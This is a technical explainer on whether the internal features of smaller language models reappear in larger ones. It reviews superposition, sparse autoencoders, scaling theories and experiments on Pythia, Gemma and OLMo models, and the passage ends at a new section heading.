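# Whether Smaller Models' Internal Features Are Subsets of Larger Models' Features

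## What it means for one model's features to be contained in another's

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of the work involves looking for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally and uses, such as "this text is French". Researchers don't yet know what happens to a small language model's features in a larger one. Inclusion is the claim that the larger model has all of them, along with others. The larger model may instead replace a coarse feature with several finer ones, organize the same information differently, or lack some of the features.

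The question matters because, according to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers have done their most detailed analyses on small models, often toy models with only a few layers, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). If small models' features do not appear in large ones, much of that knowledge describes models that hardly anyone uses.

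### Layers, activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token using a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. These numbers are the model's activations, and the length of each vector is the model's width.

Most language models are transformers, in which all the layers work on one running vector per token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back. The paper puts the stream's width at hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It also points out that rotating the whole stream, together with the matrices that read from it and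 write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Single coordinates therefore have no fixed meaning. Coordinate 17 of a small model has no reason to correspond to coordinate 17 of a large one, so anyone comparing the two models has to find the correspondence first.

The usual working hypothesis is that features are directions in this space. "French" would be a vector, and French text would push the activations along it. But the word "feature" has several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists uses of it for single neurons (the individual units of a layer), for directions and for the nodes of circuits. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace part of the confusion to a distinction philosophers draw between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal thing that represents,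 and its content, which is the property represented. Below, "feature" means the content, provided the model has and uses a vehicle for it. Two models can represent the same content with quite different vehicles, and they nearly always will, because the stream can be rotated freely.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) was written with a well-known definition in mind, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The definition suited that paper, but it can't be used to test whether a small model's features are contained in a larger model's, because it makes every feature of the small model one that a large enough model also has.

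### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition, so a model of width 512 can have more than 512 features. "Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated this in very small networks trained on synthetic data. In one case, a network had two dimensions in which to store five features of unequal importance. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

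Features arranged as the corners of a pentagon interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so when one feature is fully on, a simple projection onto its neighbour's direction gives 0.31 instead of 0. A network can filter out errors of this size as long as the features rarely occur together. A model's width is therefore not a measure of how many features it has, and a small model could in principle hold the same features as a larger one, packed more tightly.

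Since nobody can read the directions off the weights, researchers estimate them, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, separate network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied to a one-layer transformer, an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ becomes

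$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}) + c_i\big).$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction, each $f_i$ is how strongly that direction is present, $\mathbf{b}$ and $c_i$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalizes both reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths. The second penalty drives most of the strengths to zero on any given input. The list of directions is called the dictionary, and each entry is called a latent. The researcher chooses the dictionary's size $F$.

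In the pentagon, suppose only "French" is on, with strength 1. The readings along the five directions are then 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. An SAE that multiplies each reading by 1.45 and subtracts 0.45 gets 1, 0, −1.62, −1.62 and 0, to within rounding. ReLU sets the negative values to 0, leaving 1 for French and 0 for the other four features, so the SAE has recovered five strengths from two numbers.

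A latent is an estimate and may not correspond to a feature that the model uses. Each SAE also learns its own dictionary of latents, and as *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out, the entries in two models' dictionaries don't come already matched.

### The models in the comparisons

To isolate the effect of size, researchers compare models within a family, meaning models of several sizes that one developer built and trained in nearly the same way. The cleanest such family is Pythia. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight models on the same data in the same order, ranging from 70 million parameters (6 layers, width 512) to 12 billion (36 layers, width 5,120). Even in this family, a model with more parameters isn't always larger in every dimension. The 1-billion-parameter model is twice as wide as the 410-million-parameter model but has 16 layers instead of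 24. GPT-2, an older family from OpenAI, has four models ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

Google's Gemma 2 models have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, with widths of 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608. They are popular because *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides ready-made SAEs for every layer of the two smaller models and for selected layers of the largest. They are a less clean test of the effect of size because their training also differed. According to the technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), the 27-billion model was trained from scratch on 13 trillion tokens. The 9-billion and 2-billion models were trained by distillation, learning to match a larger model's predicted probabilities, on 8 trillion and 2 trillion tokens respectively. A small Gemma 2 model may therefore share a feature with a large one because of the teacher, or lack one because of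 its shorter training. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes a successor suite, Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### How the question arose

The question was first asked about networks of the same size. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting points. The classifiers were almost equally accurate, between 58.65% and 58.84%, and the team asked whether the networks had also learned the same features. For each unit in one network, they looked for the unit in another whose activations correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, these best correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. The networks shared a core of features, and each also had some rare ones that the other lacked.

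Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks in *Zoom In*. The third, universality, is that similar features and similar circuits (the subsets of components and connections that carry out a task) form across different models and tasks. They had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four vision architectures, but called this evidence anecdotal. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still lists universality among the field's core hypotheses.

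Universality concerns what separately trained models have in common, while inclusion requires the larger model to have everything the smaller one has, however much else it contains. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) made this distinction explicit in *Towards Universality*. They divided universality by what varies between the models (training, size, architecture, language or modality), and under size they asked whether larger models contain the features and circuits of smaller ones and, if so, what they build on top. They tested architecture rather than size, comparing Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, a non-transformer model of similar size.

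*What, Where, and How* criticizes most of this literature for treating universality as a single yes-or-no question. The same criticism applies to inclusion, which can mean at least three things.

### Concepts, linear information and function

Take a small model and a large one, and let $\mathbf{x}_S$ and $\mathbf{x}_L$ be their activations on the same text.

- Concept inclusion: every property that the small model represents and uses, the large model represents and uses too.
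- Linear inclusion: one can compute the small model's activations from the large model's with a linear map, so that $\mathbf{x}_S \approx M\mathbf{x}_L + \mathbf{c}$ for some fixed matrix $M$ and vector $\mathbf{c}$, on new text as well as on the text used to fit them.
- Functional inclusion: each feature does the same causal work in both, so that turning it up or down changes the output in the same way.

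An invented example shows how these differ. The small model has five features, each with its own dimension: French text, computer code, negative tone, being inside quotation marks, and numbers. The large model is wider, and its internals could take several forms.

Suppose the large model carries the same five strengths in its first five coordinates and something else in the rest. The matrix $M$ then copies those five coordinates, and both concept and linear inclusion hold. But functional inclusion fails if "French" makes French words more likely to come next in the small model, while in the large model another feature has that effect and "French" only selects the style of quotation mark. An engineer who suppressed "French" to stop the large model from writing French would get odd punctuation instead, even though the same method works on the small model.

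Suppose both models have a feature for negative tone. In the small model, its strength equals the number of negative words in a passage. In the large model, it is either on or off, and no other feature tracks the count. In both models, it makes words like "unfortunately" more likely. The feature represents the same concept and has a similar effect in both, but linear inclusion fails because three passages that differ only in having one, two or three negative words produce the same vector in the large model, and no map can turn one vector into three different ones.

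Linear inclusion can also hold by itself. The large model might encode which token it has just processed. A linear map could then add up the directions for the ten digits to reproduce the small model's "number" feature. If no later layer uses that sum, the large model contains the information but does not have the feature in the sense of using it.

Milder versions of these cases occur in real networks. Olah and colleagues warned that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies could correlate highly and still be importantly different features. Bricken and colleagues compared latents from two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed, to measure how far latents with similar activations also have similar effects. In the most extreme pair, the activations correlated at 0.98, but the effects on next-token predictions correlated negatively across the whole vocabulary.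 Both latents fire on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and both predict the full stop after it. Bricken and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to tokens that had no chance of coming next. When they weighted the effects by the tokens that did come next, latents that fired together mostly helped with the same predictions. This is reassuring for one-layer models, where a latent is one step from the output, but it doesn't show whether the same holds in deep models, where a latent's effects pass through many later layers.

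Which version of containment holds matters most when someone wants to act on it. *Position* (2025), which argues for requiring frontier AI companies to release small "analog" models for safety research, predicts that an intervention found in a 1-billion-parameter model will steer the same concepts in a model of 70 billion or more. This is a claim of functional inclusion. In partial support, the paper cites Bricken and colleagues for a near one-to-one mapping between the features of 70-million- and 1-billion-parameter models, but the two transformers they compared were the same size. Even a true one-to-one mapping would not show whether the matched features have the same effects in both models.

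### Refinement, reorganization and loss

If inclusion fails, it can fail in different ways, and different observations point to each.

Refinement means that several finer features in the large model replace one coarse feature in the small one. For example, "French prose" and "French verse" might replace "French". The large model would then have a set of latents that each fire on some of the coarse feature's inputs and together cover all of them. Adding their activations recovers the coarse feature, so linear inclusion still holds. Whether concept inclusion holds depends on how strictly it is defined, since the large model may have no single feature for French. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), which studied Serbian text in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, offers a possible case. Representations of paraphrases grew slightly less alike as model size increased. The suggested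 explanation is that larger models separate shades of wording that smaller ones merge, but the similarity figures alone cannot confirm this.

Enlarging an SAE's dictionary can split one latent into several even when the model stays the same. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) with a dictionary of 512 entries, three with 4,096, and many more with 16,384. A researcher who compares a small model's dictionary with a larger dictionary from a large model may therefore see finer latents only because the second dictionary is larger. Enlarging the small model's dictionary as well can test for this. If the finer latents appear there too, the small model already made the distinction. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that dictionaries of different sizes give different views of one idealized set of features. Williams and colleagues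 doubt that a network needs to have one correct decomposition, and if they are right, whether one set of features is finer than another always depends on the purpose.

In reorganization, the large model handles the same material differently. It performs at least as well as the small model on the relevant inputs, and some readout recovers the information, but the two models' latents either do not match one to one or match but respond differently to interventions. Li's team found a mild form of this between networks of equal size: groups of units spanned the same small subspaces, but the particular directions within them differed. When latents match in their activations but differ in function, only interventions can distinguish reorganization from inclusion.

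Outright loss is the hardest to establish because it is a claim of absence. The evidence for it is that no latent in the large model matches, no map recovers the feature, and the large model's output does not respond to the property. Each of these could also reflect a poor SAE or chance. To measure how much to expect from chance, Wang's group found each Pythia-160M latent's highest correlation with any latent in a comparison model. The average was 0.681 against Mamba, 0.725 against a second Pythia of the same size with a different random seed, and 0.806 when they only trained a new set of SAEs on the same Pythia. A feature can therefore appear to be missing even when a model is compared with itself, and a gap between a small and a large model is evidence about size only to the extent that it exceeds the gap between two models of the same size.

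### Why inclusion has a direction

If a large model has all of a small model's features plus others that the small model lacks, inclusion holds only from small to large. A similarity score that doesn't depend on the order of the models can't capture this asymmetry.

A symmetric similarity score can be the same whether or not a large model has all of a small model's features. Suppose the score is the number of features the two models share divided by the number of distinct features across both. If the small model has five features and the large one has ten, including all five, the score is 5/10, or 0.5. If the large model instead has seven features, including only four of the small model's five, the score is 4/8, which is also 0.5. The share of the small model's features that reappear in the large one distinguishes the two cases, since it is 5/5 in the first and 4/5 in the second. Many common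 measures for comparing whole representations are symmetric, so a high value can show that two models are alike without showing that either contains the other.

Wang and colleagues' best-match score is directional, and they report it in both directions. Directional matching has difficulties that Li and colleagues had already met. In their hypothetical example, one network covers human faces with six filters and another covers the same subspace with five. Under strict one-to-one pairing, the sixth filter gets an almost unrelated partner and looks like a lost feature, though nothing is missing. Letting several filters share a partner avoids this error, but then five distinct features of a small model can all pair with one broad feature of a large model, and each counts as found.

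## Theories of what extra size lets a network learn

A language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls roughly as a power law in the number of parameters. Several theories explain this by what the added parameters let a network learn, but they differ on whether a large network keeps everything a small one learns. In some theories, the large network has everything the small one has, plus rarer things. In others, both have the same features, and the large one stores them with less error. In some simple learning problems, the best large solution leaves out what the best small one contained.

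### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge consists of indivisible pieces called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and a network either has it or doesn't. Quanta that are needed more often in text reduce the loss more, and a well-trained network learns those first. The model also assumes that these frequencies follow a power law, so the $k$-th most used quantum helps on a share $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ of tokens.

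The power law in the loss follows in two steps. Suppose that each token depends on only one quantum, and that its loss is $b$ before the network learns that quantum and $a$ afterwards. A network with the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

$$L_n \approx a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k, \qquad \sum_{k>n} p_k \;\propto\; \int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta $n$ is proportional to the parameter count $N$, and the loss above the floor $a$ falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for the six smallest Pythia models they tested (a seventh, larger model didn't fit the trend). At that exponent, halving the loss above the floor takes about 4,200 times as many quanta, so most of the quanta a large model adds must be very rarely useful.

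In this model, a smaller network's quanta are a subset of a larger network's. A network with 1,000 quanta has the 1,000 most used ones, and a network with 2,000 has those and the next 1,000. But the fixed order is an assumption, and the loss curves can't confirm it, since a large network that did everything differently could have the same loss. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that scaling might totally change what networks learn instead of adding quanta.

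Michaud and colleagues did build a dataset where the mechanism can be seen. It has 500 subtasks, and each is to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits of a 100-bit string is odd or even. Extra bits indicate which subtask to do, and the subtasks' frequencies follow a power law. As the researchers widened a one-layer network from 10 to 500 neurons, it learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask had an approximate size below which networks failed at it, and the smooth overall curve was an average over many such jumps. The results were noisier when they varied the network's size than the amount of data, possibly because the random starting weights influence which subtasks a network learns. If so, even here a larger network might not learn every subtask that a particular smaller one learned.

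Language models fit this theory less neatly. On most tokens, the Pythia models' loss improved at several sizes instead of dropping once. This could be because most tokens depend on many quanta, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also looked for quanta directly by grouping tokens that called for similar adjustments to the model's parameters. Group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, and the method's uncertainty was at least 0.2. Because the method takes a lot of compute, they applied it only to the smallest Pythia model, so it provides no evidence about whether a larger one has the same quanta.

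### Competition and superposition

The quantization model treats skills as independent, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found that skills interact during training. They trained a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rare task took about twice as long to learn, rather than the roughly ten times expected if the tasks were independent. Rapid progress on it began only when the network had finished learning the frequent one.

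Their explanation is that tasks compete for the network's updates. Some optimizers use only the sign of each component of the gradient (the direction in which changing the parameters increases the loss fastest). With such an optimizer, the frequent task determines nearly all the signs while its gradient is large, so the rare task has almost no influence. Once the network has learned the frequent task, that task's gradient shrinks to nearly zero and the rare task determines the signs. More frequent tasks are still learned first, as in the quantization model, but sequential learning also appeared when one task depended on another. When a skill is learned can therefore depend on its prerequisites as well as on how often it is needed to predict text.

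It's also unclear whether the things to be learned are discrete. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* uses percolation theory, the physics of how connected clusters form, to derive two kinds of dataset. One consists of separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, which matches the quantization model. The other is dominated by a single smooth, low-dimensional surface, and the network approximates a function on it. A larger network approximates the same function more closely, which is more like refinement than adding new skills.

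In the quantization model, a small network leaves out the features it has no room for, but a network can also store the extra features in superposition and tolerate the interference, as in the pentagon example. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) built toy networks that could do either. The networks compressed many features, some much more frequent than others, into $m$ dimensions and then tried to recover them. By changing a training setting that shrinks or enlarges the weights, they controlled how many features a network of a given width stored.

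When the setting discouraged superposition, the networks represented only the most frequent features, roughly one per dimension, and left out the rest. The loss was then roughly proportional to the total frequency of the omitted features, much as in the quantization model. When the setting encouraged superposition, the networks stored essentially all the features in overlapping directions. The loss then came from the overlaps, and it fell in proportion to $1/m$ over a wide range of frequency distributions, where $m$ is the network's width. This is because many directions sharing $m$ dimensions have squared overlaps of about $1/m$ at best, so doubling the width halves the interference.

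Liu, Liu and Gore found that four families of open language models have strong superposition. If the toy model describes them well, a small model also has the rare features, but they are noisier. Concept inclusion then holds almost trivially, because both models have the same features. However, the wider toy networks stored more features strongly. A network of width $m$ stored about $m^2/2$ features at more than unit length, which gives 50 at width 10 and 800 at width 40. A researcher could easily detect a feature in the wide network, miss its faint counterpart in the narrow one, and wrongly conclude that the wide network had added it. The toy model has no transformer layers, so it describes how features are stored but not how a network computes them.

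### Which features a network of a given width keeps

The most explicit argument for inclusion is in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines what a large model learns that a small one would fail to learn from the same data, even with unlimited training. It starts with a setting simple enough for a proof.

Each training example is a random vector $\mathbf{x}$ that belongs to one of several tasks, and task $k$ appears with frequency $\pi_k$. The correct answer for task $k$ depends on where $\mathbf{x}$ lies along certain perpendicular directions $\mathbf{b}_{k,1}, \mathbf{b}_{k,2}, \dots$, which are the task's features. The eigenvalues $\lambda_{k,1} \ge \lambda_{k,2} \ge \dots$ measure the importance of each feature. A task whose eigenvalues shrink slowly is complex, because a good answer needs many features. The directions for different tasks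 are also perpendicular to each other. The network uses one linear encoder for all the tasks to compress $\mathbf{x}$ into $N$ numbers, where $N$ is the network's width. A separate linear decoder for each task then computes the answer from those numbers.

For any given encoder, the best decoders recover whatever part of the answer lies in the $N$-dimensional subspace that the encoder preserves. The remaining loss is the part outside it. Losing feature $j$ of task $k$ adds $\lambda_{k,j}$ to the loss on that task, and because the task appears with frequency $\pi_k$, it adds

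$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

to the overall loss. Huang and colleagues call this number the feature's utility. If the columns of $U$ are $N$ perpendicular unit vectors spanning the preserved subspace, the loss is

$$L(U) = \mathrm{Tr}(Q) - \mathrm{Tr}(U^\top Q\,U), \qquad Q = \sum_{k,j} u_{k,j}\,\mathbf{b}_{k,j}\mathbf{b}_{k,j}^\top .$$

The first term is the sum of all the utilities, and the second is the part that the network captures. By a standard result in linear algebra, the captured part is greatest when the subspace contains the $N$ directions with the largest eigenvalues of $Q$. Those eigenvalues are the utilities, so the best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ most useful features.

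For example, suppose task A has frequency 0.7, task B has frequency 0.3, and each task has three features with eigenvalues 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The table ranks the six features by utility.

| Feature | Utility | Smallest width that keeps it | Loss left at that width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.700 | 1 | 0.661 |
| B1 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.300 | 2 | 0.361 |
| A2 | 0.7 × 1/4 = 0.175 | 3 | 0.186 |
| A3 | 0.7 × 1/9 = 0.078 | 4 | 0.108 |
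| B2 | 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.075 | 5 | 0.033 |
| B3 | 0.3 × 1/9 = 0.033 | 6 | 0 |

A network of width 3 keeps A1, B1 and A2, which leaves a loss of 0.186. More than half of that loss comes from task B, although B makes up 30% of the examples. A network of width 5 keeps the same three features and adds A3 and B2, and the loss falls to 0.033.

The nesting depends on both networks training on the same mixture of tasks. If the width-5 network were trained on the reverse mixture, with 30% A and 70% B, it would lack A3, which a width-4 network trained on the original mixture has. The theorem therefore applies more naturally to Pythia, whose sizes all saw the same data, than to Gemma 2, whose sizes were trained differently.

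Huang and colleagues checked the prediction by training networks of many widths on 32 tasks, and the loss on each task closely matched the calculation. Tasks beyond a network's capacity stayed unlearned even when the team trained networks of six widths for a million steps, ten times the usual length.

### How small networks lose rare tasks

The small network could learn any task in this setting if trained on it alone, but competition from the other tasks stops it. Huang and colleagues showed that common tasks change the encoder only through the error that remains on them. If $\delta$ is that error, weighted by frequency, and $\mu_1$ is the largest utility among the common tasks, the size of their combined gradient is at most $2\sqrt{\mu_1\delta}$. A wide network can make $\delta$ very small, after which the common tasks hardly affect the encoder. Because a narrow network always has some error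 left on the common tasks, they keep changing its parameters.

A rare feature can stay in the network only if its utility is higher than that of the weakest common feature that occupies a dimension. In the example, if A is the common task, the rare feature is B1, with a utility of 0.3. At width 1, A1 occupies the only dimension and has a utility of 0.7, so any move towards B1 increases the loss and training reverses it. At width 2, the weakest occupant would be A2, with a utility of 0.175, so B1 displaces it.

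A single neuron can quickly forget a rare task. If the neuron's direction is close to that of a common task but tilted slightly towards the rare one, each update on the common task multiplies the tilt by about $1-2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and 100 common updates pass before the next rare example, only about 13% of the tilt remains.

To see whether this happens in training, the team withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied the missing examples in one batch, keeping the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the rare task from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks retained enough for the next batch to add to. So when a small network lacks a feature, the cause may be the rest of its training data more than a limit on what it can represent, and a different mixture could produce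 the feature.

### The test on OLMo models

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same effects in language models. They trained open OLMo models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, in which they planted two artificial tasks. For each task, they picked 100 random tokens and assigned them the numbers 0 to 99. Each example was two of these tokens followed by an answer. In the comparison task, the answer showed whether the first number was smaller than the second. In the modular addition task, the answer was the token for the sum, with any hundreds dropped, so 70 plus 50 gave 20. The models trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and were tested on the other half to see whether they had learned the rule.

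The frequency of the planted examples ranged from $7.8\times10^{-3}$ down to $2.4\times10^{-8}$, or one example every ten batches. The larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than the smaller ones. On modular addition, only larger models trained on frequent examples went from memorizing the training pairs to answering new ones. Models learned less well when the comparison examples came in bunches with longer gaps between them, even when the total number was the same, as the account of forgetting predicts.

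The team also looked inside a model that had learned the comparison task and found one direction in the first layer that encoded a token's place in the order from 0 to 99. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from another input, the model's answer changed as expected 96% of the time, which shows that the model used the feature. They also counted each model's Fourier modes, the sines and cosines of various frequencies that represent numbers in models that have learned modular addition. Larger models and models that had seen the tasks more often had a clearer encoding of the order and more Fourier modes.

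These measurements support the claim that size adds features, but they are weaker evidence about whether size preserves them. A count of Fourier modes doesn't show whether the 1-billion-parameter model has all the modes found in the 300-million-parameter model. The count is also a total across layers, and the smallest model has 8 layers while the others have 16. More importantly, the team looked for features of tasks that large models learn and small ones don't. Testing inclusion requires looking for features that a small model has and a large one might lack.

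Huang and colleagues used gradient measurements to examine the mechanism. For the first-layer neurons most involved in the comparison task, they measured the similarity between the direction of the actual updates and the direction that would improve the task, on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). In batches containing planted examples, the similarity averaged 0.08 for the 1-billion model and 0.04 for the 300-million model, while in the 20-million model it varied widely from batch to batch. They then isolated the part of the update that came from ordinary text. In the 1-billion model, its similarity to the task direction was practically zero (0.00008, with a spread of 0.02), so ordinary text had little effect on the task. In the 20-million model, the similarity averaged 0.10, with a spread of 0.09. Despite the positive average, this much variation meant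 that ordinary text mostly moved the neurons at random, and that movement would erase a signal that arrives only every hundred batches.

### From nested subspaces to shared features

In the linear setting, inclusion holds in every sense distinguished earlier. Let $U_S$ and $U_L$ be the encoders of the small and the large network, so that their activations are $\mathbf{x}_S = U_S^\top\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}_L = U_L^\top\mathbf{x}$. Because the small network's subspace lies inside the large one's,

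$$\mathbf{x}_S = M\mathbf{x}_L \quad\text{with}\quad M = U_S^\top U_L ,$$

and the map is exact. Both networks also use each shared feature in the same way, since deleting it removes the same part of the answer in both.

But the theorem determines only which subspace a network preserves, not the individual directions within it, because a decoder can undo any rotation of the encoder. A width-2 network in the example could have one neuron for A1 and another for B1, or one for their sum and another for their difference, with the same loss. Comparing the two versions neuron by neuron would reveal no good match, even though they contain identical information. Sparse data can sometimes single out individual directions, but the inputs here are Gaussian noise, which has the same distribution in every direction.

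The prediction is weaker still when features have nearly equal utility. A3 and B2 have utilities of 0.078 and 0.075, so a width-4 network that kept B2 instead of A3 would have a loss only 0.003 higher. Training that stops slightly short of the optimum could produce either network. Real text presumably has many features of nearly equal utility, and which of them a network learns near the limit of its capacity may be almost arbitrary.

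The theorem depends more on linearity than on its other main assumption, that the tasks are perpendicular. If the tasks overlapped, the best subspaces would still be nested, because that part of the proof works for any mixture of tasks, but the directions would blend several tasks instead of each belonging to one. Without linearity, the argument fails. A linear network of width $N$ can capture at most $N$ features perfectly, whereas a nonlinear one can store many more in superposition, and its best arrangement at one width may not extend its best arrangement at a smaller width.

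Clustering shows how nesting can fail. Suppose a program describes a set of points by a few centres, and each point's error is its squared distance to the nearest centre. For two points at −1 and 1, the best single centre is 0. The best two centres are −1 and 1, which leave no error, so the larger solution doesn't contain the smaller one. The change here is only a refinement, though, because one coarse group splits into two and the average of the new centres is the old one.

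With more points, adding a group can also redraw the existing ones. Take six points at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The best two groups are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. The best three are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. The middle group contains a point from each old group, so a point's new group doesn't always determine its old one. The extra capacity caused this reorganization. A neural network layer that sorts inputs into categories might reorganize in a similar way, though neural networks aren't clustering programs. The theorem can't rule this out, because it describes a network that doesn't have to sort anything.

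### Whether networks of different widths learn the same features

In another theory, width hardly affects what a network learns. If developers adjust the initial weights and learning rates correctly as they widen a network, its behaviour approaches a limit in which the neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from a single distribution. A wider network is a larger sample from that distribution, so it has more neurons of the same kinds. Apart from sampling noise, the narrow network then has every feature the wide one has, which is a stronger claim than that its features are a subset of the wide network's.

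Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested how well actual networks fit this description by training image classifiers and transformers at many widths, each time with the adjustment the theory requires. Early in training, sufficiently wide networks agreed in their losses, their predictions on individual inputs, their attention patterns and which inputs they represented as similar. On an easy image task, networks with as few as 128 channels per layer agreed for a full pass through five million images. Agreement required a width of about 512 on ImageNet, a harder image dataset, and about 4,000 for a transformer trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

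The narrower networks eventually fell behind, and the width needed to agree with the wider ones grew with the length of training. Most Pythia models are narrower than 4,000, and they trained on far more text than Wikitext-103 contains, so by the end of training they are probably well outside the range where width makes no difference. Random variation in the starting weights explains only part of the gap, because averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes that variation, and the average still did worse than one wide network.

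Vyas and colleagues traced part of this remaining gap to a change in the patterns the networks learn. They analysed the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the output on another. The kernel breaks down into patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue that determines how quickly the network learns it. Across widths, the eigenvalues stayed nearly the same but the patterns changed, so that in narrower networks more of the task fell into patterns that are slow to learn. This counts indirectly against strict nesting, because the patterns would have stayed the same if narrow networks merely learned fewer of them. However, the patterns describe how a network responds to training, and a change in them needn't mean a change in features like "French". The evidence also comes from small fully connected networks and image classifiers, not from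 language models.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern of agreement and divergence in language models. They plotted the loss on the comparison task against the loss on general text. When the task was fairly common, at frequencies of $2.4\times10^{-6}$ and above, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve, and the larger ones moved along it faster. At $2.4\times10^{-7}$, or one example per batch, the smaller models left the curve one by one and levelled off. This supports a version of inclusion in which models of different sizes learn common things alike and differ on rare ones, but it doesn't establish it, because two models can follow the same loss curve with different internals.

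### Planted taxonomies

In all the theories described so far, a larger network keeps the useful things a smaller one learns, even if it arranges them differently. But a small network might learn some things because it is small. If it doesn't have room to store many separate facts, it may learn a general rule that covers them, while a larger network might store the facts individually and not learn the rule.

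Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues found signs of this in *Latent Taxonomies* (October 2026). They studied a kind of generalization familiar from psychology: people who hear that robins have a certain bone expect sparrows to have it too, and are less sure about whales. The team invented eight creatures with made-up names and arranged them in a tree of categories. Creatures in the same category shared made-up properties, and siblings at the lowest level had six in common. The training text stated which creature had which property but never mentioned the categories. One further property appeared with only one creature. For that creature's sibling, the team measured how much more probability the model assigned to this property than to properties of creatures in other categories. A large difference means the model generalizes along the tree.

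Sobotka and colleagues mixed these sentences into the continued training of Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and of OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion. Given the same amount of invented text, the larger models generalized less. The smallest model in each family generalized most, and the contrast was clearest between the smallest and the largest. Larger Pythia models also memorized the individual facts faster. The researchers suggest that fast memorization removes the pressure to group the creatures into categories.

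These results seem to conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, whose larger models were better at learning general rules. The amount of material to memorize may explain the difference. The comparison and addition tasks each had 5,000 training pairs, while the tree contained only 48 pairings of a creature with a shared property. The two teams also measured different things, since a model that fails on new addition problems is wrong, but one that doesn't extend a property to the sibling contradicts nothing in its training text, which never gives the sibling that property.

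If the suggested explanation is correct, it is a problem for the idea that added size only adds features, because a small model could have a category feature that a larger model trained on the same text has only faintly or not at all. But the experiment doesn't show that any feature is missing. It compared sizes using only the models' output probabilities, and a model can represent a category without using it to guess new properties. All the models were trained on the same amount of invented text, and Sobotka and colleagues note that larger models may form the categories after more exposure. Each model also kept the learning rate from its original training, so size may not have been the only difference.

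The team grouped the creatures by the similarity of their internal representations in two of the smaller models. This recovered the whole tree from the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and nearly all of it from Pythia-160M. Doing the same for Pythia-2.8B and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 would help show whether the larger models lack the categories or just rely on them less.

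## Comparing whole representations across model sizes

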